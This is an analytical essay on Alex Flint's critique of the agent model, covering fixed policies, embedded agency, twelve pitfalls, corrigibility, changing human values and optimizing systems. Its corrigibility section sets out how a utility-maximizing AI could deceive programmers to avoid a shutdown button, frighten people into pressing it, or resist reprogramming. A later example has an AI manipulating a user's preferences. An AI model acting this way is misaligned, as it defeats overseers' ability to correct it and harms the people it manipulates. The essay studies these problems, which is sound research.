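# Alex Flint's "Pitfalls of the Agent Model" and the Dispute over Agent Boundaries

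## The agent model and Flint's objection to it

The agent model describes the world as two parts, an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent observations, the agent sends back actions, and nothing else passes between them. Economists and control engineers use versions of the model, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In April 2021 Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want), published two essays on consecutive days that warn against relying on the model too much. The essays raise different doubts, and a reader can accept either without the other. "Beware over-use of the agent model" questions the separation of agent from environment. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (2021) mainly criticizes a consequence of that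 separation, which Flint calls the fixed policy assumption. Under this assumption, the environment changes over time but the agent's rule for choosing actions does not.

Flint accepts that the model works. For an AI that plays Atari games, the environment is the state of the game, the observations are grids of pixels, and the actions are the moves the game allows. For a robot vacuum, the environment is a floor with obstacles on it, an observation is the bump signal when the robot touches a wall, and an action is turning the left or right wheel forwards or backwards at some speed. Unlike the Atari player, the vacuum is physically inside its environment, but Flint still thinks the model is a sensible way to design a robot vacuum. An agent in this sense needs only a procedure for turning observations into actions, not a goal, so a robot that drives forward until it hits a wall and then stops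 is an agent.

### The notation

Written out, the model has three ingredients. A history $h$ is the record of all past actions and observations. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. An environment $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ once the agent has taken action $a$ after that history. (Rewards, where there are any, can travel as part of the observation.) Multiplying the two step by step gives the probability of any course of events:

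$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\mu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction with different notation and treats "agent" and "policy" as synonyms.

The actions, observations and histories in that formula have a time index, but the agent's rule $\pi$ and the environment's rule $\mu$ do not, so the environment's rule is as fixed as the agent's. A game "changes" in the sense that its response depends on everything that has happened so far, but a policy's response can depend on the same history. Flint objects to a picture in which the world changes while the agent stays fixed. That picture comes partly from how people read the formula, because they think of the environment as its current state and of the agent as its rule.

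Much of reinforcement learning uses a narrower version, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the complete state of the environment and the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent sees only part of the state, so it can benefit from remembering earlier observations. Flint grants that neither definition requires an unchanging policy, but the standard methods for solving these problems generally do.

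### Three meanings of "fixed policy"

Flint uses the phrase for several things. One passage concerns neural networks whose coefficients stay the same from one time step to the next, another concerns source code that does not change while it runs, and a third concerns a robot vacuum whose memory might one day be corrupted by a cosmic ray. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses three terms that help distinguish these meanings. The agent function is the abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to what it does, the agent program is the code that implements this mapping, and the architecture is the machine that runs the code.

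On the strongest reading, a fixed policy is a rule that never learns, so the system responds to a situation the same way each time, even if that response failed before. Engineers trained many famous systems at length, then froze them for use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix". Their examples range from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

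But a fixed policy can also be an unchanging program that learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state and revises it after every step. As the table changes, so does the action the system prefers in a given state. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that such a learner still follows one policy throughout if "policy" means a mapping from whole histories to actions, because the history determines the table, which determines the action. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that any agent behaves as though it were switching between simpler agents as its history grows, so learning of any kind fits inside a single function of the history.

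A system may still learn after its parameters are frozen. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network's parameters stay constant after training but its behaviour improves as its input fills up with past actions, results and rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats a hypothesis that the trained network runs some learning algorithm of its own each time it processes that input.

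The remaining meaning is that the hardware always runs the program correctly. Flint observes that a physical computer changes at every level from moment to moment, and that error correction lets engineers speak of one program running for years. Assuming correct execution is a very good approximation for a robot vacuum. Theorists tend to keep this assumption even after giving up the unchanging program. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites two earlier models in which the agent rewrites its own code, and says that in both the code runs on "unalterable program execution hardware".

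### Alexei and Emmy

Flint names *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) as the inspiration for *Pitfalls*. *Embedded Agency* is a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and it compares two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom".

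Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through set inputs and outputs. The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers, which are all computable.

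Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. Which action she takes is one more fact about that world, and there is no controller in her hand that belongs to some other realm. Embedded agents like her have four properties:

- they lack well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment, so they cannot hold a full model of it;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
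- they consist of the same sort of parts as the rest of the environment.

The four overlap. For instance, a large enough world may contain copies of Emmy, which makes it unclear which outputs are hers.

Of Emmy's problems, only self-improvement bears directly on whether a policy stays fixed. The others would remain even if her program never changed, as an example from Demski and Garrabrant illustrates. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its program searches for proofs about what each choice pays. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

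This is less safe than it sounds because the agent's choice is part of the world it is proving things about. Take the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". In logic, a conditional with a false premise is true, so the sentence is true whenever the agent takes the $5. A proof of it, together with the fact that taking the $5 pays $5, would make the agent take the $5, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would guarantee its truth, then the system can prove the statement. The agent can therefore prove the sentence about the $10, so given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though its code has not changed.

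Other researchers have since made the complaint about separation on its own. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the standard approach "decoupled agency" and criticize it for treating a policy as outside the world even when other agents in that world are predicting what the policy will do.

### The frame and the phenomenon

Flint begins by distinguishing a phenomenon from a frame, which is a way of seeing it. The phenomenon is that some parts of the world have unusual influence over the future. On Earth these parts are the roughly eight billion human beings, and studying them helps predict what will happen to the atoms here. The agent model is one frame for this phenomenon. It leaves out how observations reach the agent, how actions take effect and what sort of machine runs the agent's algorithm.

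Flint accepts that the agent model leaves things out, as any frame must, but objects to using it as the only frame. Someone who always uses the same frame cannot tell a feature of the world from a flaw in the frame, and the better the frame is, the easier it is to forget that they are using one. Flint recommends spending time with other frames, including weaker ones. Flint ends "Beware over-use of the agent model" by asking what a good second frame would be and does not propose one, though Flint had already written about optimizing systems, which are physical systems that tend towards a small set of target states.

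Any successful model in any science carries that danger, but AI adds another because engineers can build the thing the model describes. People who believe that deep down they are agents will conclude that any intelligent thing must be one, and will design AI accordingly. A rough description of human beings then becomes an accurate description of machines. Flint compares the mistake to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that everyone forgets the two were ever different. In a later comment, listed among *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, Flint called this first essay "my central critique of contemporary artificial intelligence discourse".

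Flint gives no case histories to support this claim about what researchers do. Behdin and colleagues offer some support by making a similar point about reinforcement learning. They trace the habit of freezing systems after training partly to the mathematics of Markov decision processes, in which an agent has nothing left to learn once it has found an optimal policy. But they also describe systems that keep learning after deployment. The code-completion system Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, with a new round of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours, and the ride-hailing company Lyft has used a matching algorithm that updates itself as rides come in. Both are reinforcement learning systems, designed with actions, observations and rewards, so designers who use this frame may be more likely to choose a rule that never learns, but they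 don't have to.

### From separation to a fixed policy

The frame keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed because only actions and observations cross the boundary between agent and environment, and neither can replace $\pi$. Actions alter only the environment. Observations lengthen $h$, and $\pi$ gives the response it would always have given to that longer $h$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as an agent whose actions adapt to what it perceives while events in the environment never overwrite its policy.

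Under separation, the agent is therefore an unchanging program running on faultless hardware. It can still learn, because $h$ can contain any amount of experience and $\pi$ can use that experience in any way. The assumption fails when something outside the history affects the action. If a programmer patches a robot overnight and no sensor records it, the same history leads to one action with the patch and another without it, so no single $\pi(a \mid h)$ describes the robot both before and after the patch.

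An obvious repair is to let some actions and observations modify the policy, but Flint rejects this. If the change can go "all the way to the bottom", so that no part of the policy is exempt, then the basic theorems of reinforcement learning stop working, along with older planning and control algorithms and the conclusions economists draw from the rational actor model. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour, fails too. If a person's goals may differ at every step, an observer can explain each action by a goal that held only at that moment, so past behaviour predicts nothing. Flint allows in a footnote that a limit on how fast goals change might rescue the method. Even constant goals are not enough by themselves, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives a reward exactly when the latest action agrees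 with that policy.

Flint asserts the breakdown for ordinary reinforcement learning without naming a theorem, and his claim depends heavily on the words "all the way to the bottom". Everitt and colleagues let each action also choose the agent's next policy, and proved that an agent makes only harmless changes if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present goals. But they had to assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modifications. The agent therefore cannot modify part of itself, and the separation remains in their model even though the policy can change.

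Flint deliberately does not examine the agent model's advantages in *Pitfalls*. Flint believes there are many, since the model has been used for a few hundred years across many disciplines, and writes that they might get an essay of their own. Flint also grants that every frame distorts something, so a list of this one's distortions cannot settle how far to demote it without some idea of how severe they are and what could replace it.

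## Do the twelve pitfalls follow from the agent model?

As evidence that the agent model distorts things badly, Flint lists twelve pitfalls, sorted by who is using the model and what they apply it to. There are six cases, because a human or a machine can apply the model to itself, to another of its own kind, or to one of the other kind. Most of the pitfalls come from assuming that the thing being modeled contains an unchanging decision algorithm.

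| Who looks at whom | Pitfall | The mistaken thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human at self | 1. Self-hatred | Something in me does harm and cannot change, so I must fight it |
| | 2. Procrastination | Delay is free, because I will be the same later |
| Human at human | 3. Hatred of others | They did harm and cannot change, so talking is useless |
| | 4. Losing at Newcomb's problem | The experts have already seen what kind of chooser I am |
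| Human at machine | 5. Agency hand-off fallacy | A powerful AI must have an unchanging algorithm |
| | 6. Forgetting the scaffold | The algorithm deserves the attention, and the sensors and motors are details |
| | 7. Standing in the machine's shoes | To design an AI, I should ask what I would do in its place |
| Machine at self | 8. Confusion about fallibility | If my actions go wrong, the environment is to blame |
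| | 9. Difficulty modifying its hardware | Nothing I do can alter my algorithm |
| Machine at human | 10. Looking for fixed values | People will always want what they want now |
| | 11. Incomprehensibility of corrigibility | Nobody could be trying to change my algorithm |
| Machine at machine | 12. Bias towards conflict | Parts of that AI's behaviour are beyond negotiation |

The last five pitfalls need an extra premise, that the AI itself uses the agent model. Flint warns that it may not, even if its designers do. Builders can use thermodynamics to insulate a house without installing a computer that understands thermodynamics, and a robot vacuum may store the shape of its own body without any concept of being an agent.

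### Fixed rules that respond

Self-hatred, hatred of others and the bias towards conflict rest on much the same inference, that someone or something that has done harm will keep doing it unless it is fought, because its algorithm cannot change. This doesn't follow even if the algorithm cannot change, because a policy gives an action for each history, and a complaint changes the history. Suppose a woman plays loud music every night until a neighbour asks her to stop, and then she stops. One unchanging rule covers both the playing and the stopping, and a neighbour who has heard only the music has no grounds for thinking that a request would fail. An agent that follows an unchanging rule can also apologise, learn from a mistake or keep a bargain.

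An observer who concludes that negotiation is useless must believe that the other party's rule ignores what people say to it. That belief relies on the strongest reading of "fixed policy", a rule that never learns, which the agent model does not require. Flint partly anticipates this objection in his example of two AIs, where the observing AI recognises that the other can choose its actions on the basis of negotiation but treats some of its behaviour as a fixed consequence of its programming. The agent model gives no reason to treat any particular behaviour as fixed in this way. If the other AI cannot overturn part of its programming, as Flint accepts may happen, the observer is not mistaken in treating the resulting behaviour as fixed.

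Self-hatred is an odder case. Flint describes people who have done harm and try to resist the algorithm responsible, then realise that the same algorithm produced the resistance, and so resist that too, without end. Flint traces this to the belief that actions come from "some place else" than the reasoning about the harm. But the agent model has only one source of actions, so someone who applied it strictly would count remorse, and the decision to do better, as products of the same policy that produced the harm. The error is to divide one person into two agents, one fighting the other.

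The agent model may still encourage bad inferences that it does not imply. But Flint offers no evidence that it leads people to hate themselves or others. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied to Flint that it was ironic that thinking of oneself as an agent could cause a lack of agency. People who hate themselves spend effort on hating that they could spend on changing, and procrastination is a clear failure to act. Flint agreed and suggested that "power" might be a better word for what these people lose. Worley also imagined people treating the agent model as one optional way of seeing themselves among many, an idea Flint liked.

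### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a predictor who foresees people's choices. In the usual version, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in the closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone.

Flint, whose version has a panel of experts, imagines a player who thinks: I am a calculating sort of person, for better or worse. The experts will have noticed and left out the larger sum, so I may as well take both boxes. Flint blames the player's belief in an unchanging algorithm. But compare two programs that never change, one that always takes the closed box and one that always takes both. Against a perfect predictor they collect $1,000,000 and $1,000 respectively. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever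 program she faces, their expected winnings are

$$\text{closed box only: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

and the program that takes one box does better whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. Being fixed costs it nothing.

Being changeable wouldn't help the player either. Flint says that in reality there is no unchanging algorithm, and that experts this good would know it. They would also have foreseen how the player was going to change and filled the box accordingly, so a change of mind would benefit the player only if the experts had predicted it.

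The standard argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not rely on the policy being fixed. The million is either already there or not, and in both cases taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The agent model makes this reasoning tempting because its environment responds only to actions, while Newcomb's predictor responds to the policy behind them. The puzzle therefore supports the doubt about separating agent from environment and has little to do with fixed policies.

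Even that support is weaker than it looks, because Flint concedes elsewhere in the essay that the agent frame includes both partial and full agency. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, distinguishes the two. A partial agent ignores some of the ways it could influence the world, such as the effect of other people's predictions about it, while a full agent considers them all. A full agent would therefore take the predictor into account and leave the $1,000 behind.

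### Agents that change themselves

The reply that a policy can respond to history is weaker against pitfalls about changes that bypass the history, like the overnight patch to a robot. Procrastination is a mixed case. Flint observes that people who put off their taxes overlook the risk that they will forget or stop caring, and that each delay strengthens the habit of delaying. The habit fits within a single policy, since past delays are part of the history. The procrastinators' mistake is to predict their later choices from how they feel now.

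Everitt and colleagues have a mathematical version of this mistake. Among agents that can replace their own policy or utility function, they compare three kinds, which differ in how they value an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi'}\big]\\
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]
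\end{aligned}$$

$u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $u_{t+1}$ is the one its action installs. $V$ is the value of everything that comes later, which each agent computes in its own way, and $\gamma$ discounts it. The superscript is the policy the agent expects to choose its later actions, either its present policy $\pi$ or the policy $\pi'$ that its action installs.

The ignorant agent expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may wreck its own circuits by accident. They add that agents built on the assumption that actions can never affect the agent are typically ignorant in this sense. For those agents, Flint's pitfall about hardware nearly follows from the proof.

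The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. For example, a chess program that plays through a text interface might discover a bug that lets one command reset its utility function to always return the maximum. A hedonistic agent would enter the command and then have no reason to play good chess. A realistic agent would refuse, because after the reset it would be content with any move and would win fewer games, which is worse by its present standards. The realistic agent still has a policy and a utility function, and it avoids the hardware pitfall because it correctly predicts its own later behaviour.

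The case for confusion about fallibility is stronger than the case for most of the other pitfalls. Suppose an AI orders a wheel to turn and the wheel turns late. An AI that uses the agent model will look for the cause in the environment because, as Flint puts it, that is where most of the model's free parameters are. If a slow motor caused the delay, this does no harm, since the AI can count the motor as part of the environment. But if a damaged memory cell changes which order the AI gives, the AI will search the environment for a fault that is in its own decision-making.

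### Would an AI understand being corrected?

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct, change or shut it down. Flint predicts that an AI which sees itself as an agent will find attempts at correction bizarre, because in its view there is nothing to change. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect resistance from an AI that understands the attempt. An AI that maximizes some utility function $U$ may learn that its programmers meant to give it a different one, $U^*$. If they change it, it will stop pursuing $U$, which is a bad outcome as measured by $U$. So by default it has a reason to stop them, if necessary by deceiving them.

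They ask four things of a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must make sure any new systems it builds are also correctable.

Soares and colleagues use a shutdown button as their test case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI values finishing its normal work at 10 and shutting down on command at 2. If it behaves normally, the programmers press the button half the time, so it expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. Misleading them lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, so it expects $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 8.3$ and chooses to mislead them. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem, since the AI now gains by getting the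 button pressed, perhaps by frightening people into it. At 10, it has no reason to give up any work to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues consider this kind of balancing, but in 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

In their model, the AI observes the button press, and its response is a fixed function of that observation and its first action. A fixed policy can therefore include "shut down when told to". The hard part is giving the AI goals that give it no incentive to interfere with the button.

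Reprogramming differs from shutdown because it replaces the policy. Flint's baffled AI resembles the ignorant agent, which does not connect changes in itself with its later behaviour. The AI that resists resembles the realistic agent, which will resist if its designers specified its first utility function wrongly and want to change it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a defect. Their proofs cover only changes an agent makes to itself, but the comparison suggests, contrary to Flint, that the AI that understands reprogramming is more dangerous than the baffled one. A baffled AI might accidentally obstruct an engineer, but it has no motive to defend its algorithm until it understands what the engineer is doing.

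### People whose values change

Flint's warning about fixed values concerns an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour and then acts on it. Such an AI would go wrong with children, whose values change as they grow up, and with adults in upheaval. Values can also shift much faster. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs, shown twice. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Models trained on people's answers made more errors with changeable participants, and those errors grew over time.

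Some of these people seem to have moved to a simpler way of deciding, but others were probably tired or distracted. For the second group, a model with fixed values and some random noise may be right. As Keswani and colleagues point out, an AI should follow a real change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but a list of choices does not show which of the two occurred.

Flint was too pessimistic in saying that inverse reinforcement learning stops working once values vary. His footnote allowing for a limit on how fast they change turned out to matter more than the main text. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that changing rewards make the problem worse, but assumptions such as "the reward rarely switches" can resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied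 a method of this sort to mice. They identified a small set of objectives that mice switched between while catching crickets, and tracked how other mice's internal rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth. Their models also predicted held-out actions. Flint's essay itself approvingly describes an earlier method for telling agents from devices that allows for switching goals.

What nobody has solved is which of a person's changing values an AI should serve, particularly when the AI can do the changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which sets how the person evaluates what happens, and they let the AI's actions affect it:

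$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Showing him the material scores −100 the first time, by his original values, and +100 each time after that, by his new ones. The total becomes positive at the third step, so an AI that maximizes it will convert Bob if it plans that far ahead. Scoring everything by Bob's initial values avoids that outcome, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away.

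Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either allows influence that people would object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective permits only policies that every version of Bob would prefer to the AI doing nothing, which in this example leaves only doing nothing. They also point out that the obvious fix, treating $\theta$ as part of the state, does not settle whose evaluation counts. Their AI is an ordinary agent with an ordinary policy, so the agent model can describe people who change, but it does not determine which version of Bob the AI should satisfy, and I don't see why a different frame would.

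The same question arises in later work. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a record of its user's preferences and updates it after feedback, for instance when the user's favourite drink changes. This works for drinks, but if Bob were drawn into conspiracy theories, a record that accurately tracked his changing preferences would not protect him. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) focus on controlling how preferences change. They want AI systems to influence people's preferences only in ways that stay coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection, though someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

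Flint had raised a related worry in an earlier online exchange about the research agenda of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which studies AIs that have to infer the goals of the people they help. Flint pointed out that this work uses the agent model twice, once when researchers think about the AI and again when the AI thinks about a human. Researchers can revise their own use of the model whenever they like, but the AI can revise its assumption that people are agents only if its designers have worked out how to let it.

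Using the model twice also produces two separate agents, each in the other's environment, with the human's values inside one boundary and the AI's algorithm inside the other. Yet Bob's assistant changes his values, and engineers who retrain an AI change its algorithm without going through its observations. Both cases raise the earlier doubt about separation, and letting $\theta$ vary addresses only one of them.

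The other researcher in the exchange asked how exactly an AI with the wrong model would misbehave. Flint called the request fair and promised to write more about the agent assumption, and the twelve pitfalls look like the result. The researcher also argued that helping something makes sense only if it is pursuing a goal. Flint replied that people can help a tree by watering it, cleaning off parasites and cutting away dead branches, whether or not it has goals. The researcher thought a tree's tendency to take in water and produce fruit was enough of a goal, but agreed that CHAI's work might not need agents in the strict sense.

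### What designers pay attention to

Forgetting the scaffold is an engineering pitfall. Designers who think mostly about the decision algorithm may neglect the sensors, motors and computers that connect it to the world, and build something fragile. The warning is fair because the agent model leaves these parts out, but it applies equally whether the algorithm is fixed or changes often.

The pitfall about standing in the machine's shoes supports the opposite conclusion. Flint's example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Flint says the question is hard to answer from Beauty's point of view, but an engineer designing a machine for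 her position can simply choose the program that serves the objective.

The arithmetic bears this out. Let the machine report a probability $q$ for heads, and penalize it by the square of its error. If the penalty applies at every waking, the engineer minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2q^2,$$

which gives $q = 1/3$. If it applies once per experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the answer is $q = 1/2$. But an engineer who picks a program in advance for its expected results is choosing a policy. Flint's recommended way out of this pitfall is a standard use of the agent model, fixed policy included.

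The agency hand-off fallacy is the pitfall with the largest stakes. Designers assume that a powerful AI must contain an unchanging algorithm, so they build one that does and permanently hand over influence when they switch it on. They then believe they must either solve a wide array of philosophical and technical problems beforehand or release something they cannot trust. Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, used this pitfall as the only example in a summary of the essay, which Flint approved. A later commenter on LessWrong agreed with the direction of the core argument but had not read the examples closely. None of these replies tests the pitfalls one by one.

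Current practice does not fit the picture of a single hand-off, because companies retrain their models and replace them with new versions, and some systems, like Cursor Tab, keep learning from their users. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), a statement of how they should behave. It asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. So at least one leading developer plans to release models before solving every problem and correct them afterwards, the option Flint said designers were missing.

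They did not have to give up the agent model to do this. Each version of Claude still takes in observations and produces actions, and Anthropic tries to train deference to oversight into the model's policy. The arrangement depends on whether that training works. Soares and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems may be very hard to correct if they don't cooperate. If a system stopped cooperating, its developers would have handed over influence whether or not its algorithm could change, but that influence could be even harder to regain from a system that kept rewriting itself.

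## Flint's alternative of describing whole physical systems

Ten months before *Pitfalls*, Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) described goal-seeking behaviour without starting from an agent. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if it is pushed partway down. A sealed building site with builders, bricks and a blueprint is another, since the builders will replace a few walls if someone removes them overnight.

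Flint treats the builders and the bricks as parts of one system and asks only what state the whole system tends toward. This description needs no observations or actions. It also has no policy to hold fixed, because a robot's program is an arrangement of memory cells, which a disturbance can change like any other part of the system. Many systems fail Flint's test because a disturbance changes where they end up. For example, moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all stop, and a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit.

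Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures:

- robustness, or how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large;
- duality, or how far it divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that this first part works on;
- retargetability, or whether a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching one.

### Robots, trees and livers

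A robot that moves a vase around a room has high duality. If someone shifts the vase, the robot retrieves it, but flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might stop it or make it carry the vase to the wrong place. The robot is clearly the part that optimizes, so the agent model fits this system well.

According to Flint, a tree has no duality between a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. It grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, replaces lost branches, and can sprout a new trunk from a stump. Natural selection cannot be the part that optimizes, because it explains how such trees came to exist and is not operating in the patch of ground where the tree grows. The tree's DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be fatal. But every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies does little, and DNA achieves nothing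 without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that feed it. The example helps to separate Flint's two doubts, because a tree has an unchanging set of instructions but no part that is separate from the thing it is growing.

The argument from copies is weaker than it looks, because an AI running on many servers, with backups of its code, would also survive damage to any one server and would still be the part that optimizes. Fragility can help an observer find the optimizing part, but that part may not be fragile if the machine is well built.

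Flint takes two other examples from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who used them against a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely an outcome that good, by some agent's preferences, would be without it. One of the examples is a bottle cap, which seems to optimize by that standard because it keeps water in the bottle when the water could be in many other places. Flint replies that the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target. A water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

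Filan's other example is a liver. People cannot earn money without one, which raises the question of whether the liver optimizes for money. Flint counts the person and the surrounding economy as an optimizing system but thinks it a mistake to ask which organ does the optimizing, much like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan later explained that he does consider a liver an optimizer, since it helps keep the body in a steady state, but not an optimizer of income. This seems the better answer, and Flint's definition can accommodate it by treating the body's chemistry as a system with its own target. It may be impossible to say whether something is an optimizer without specifying what it optimizes for.

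### The square root of two

Flint's simplest worked example is a program that finds $\sqrt{2}$ by gradient descent, which means moving a guess downhill on a curve again and again. The curve is $(x^2-2)^2$, which is lowest at $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$. At each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope, so

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - 0.001 \cdot 4x_n(x_n^2-2) = x_n\,(1.008 - 0.004\,x_n^2).$$

If the first guess is 1.0, the next is 1.004, and the program stops very close to $\sqrt{2}$ after about 1,300 steps. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, the next guess is 4.54, and later guesses keep falling toward $\sqrt{2}$. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference.

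Flint says the first guess "can be any number whatsoever" and counts every number the computer can store as a starting state, but the formula shows that this is wrong.

| First guess | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | It stays at 0, where the curve is flat |
| Between 0 and about 15.87 | It goes to $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Between about 15.87 and 21 | It changes sign once and goes to $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| Between about 21 and 22.4 | It changes sign more than once and can end at either root |
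| Above about 22.4 | It swings from side to side, further each time |

Negative guesses behave symmetrically, so even a small one, such as −1, leads to $-\sqrt{2}$. The limits come from the bracket in the formula, which turns negative when $x^2$ exceeds 252 and drops below −1 when $x^2$ exceeds 502. From 20, the program jumps to −11.84 and then settles at $-\sqrt{2}$. From 23, it goes to −25.5, then to 40.5, and diverges.

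The definition still holds, and Flint writes elsewhere in the same essay that every basin has an edge. But the basin depends on what counts as the target. If only $\sqrt{2}$ counts, the basin is the range from 0 to 15.87 plus some scattered bands further out. If either root counts, it is nearly every starting point within 22.4 of zero. The basin also depends on the code as well as the curve, since halving the step size would move the outer edge to almost 32. That supports Flint's advice to study the computer and the problem together.

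A more serious limitation is that Flint's definition only covers systems that approach a target over time. A program could find the same lowest point in one step by solving an equation. Most people would say that this program optimizes too, but it has no basin for the definition to describe.

### A smiley face in the Game of Life

In May 2021 Flint applied the whole-system view to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

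Flint imagines a square board $10^{30}$ cells wide. A player sets up one corner, a square $10^{20}$ cells wide, and the rest of the board starts at random. The control question is whether the player can choose a pattern for the corner that will eventually make the whole board look like a smiley face. No pattern can work on every board. If the opposite corner happens to contain the same pattern turned upside down, and the rest is empty, the board will stay symmetrical forever, and a smiley face does not have that symmetry. Flint therefore asks only for a pattern that works on 99 percent of boards.

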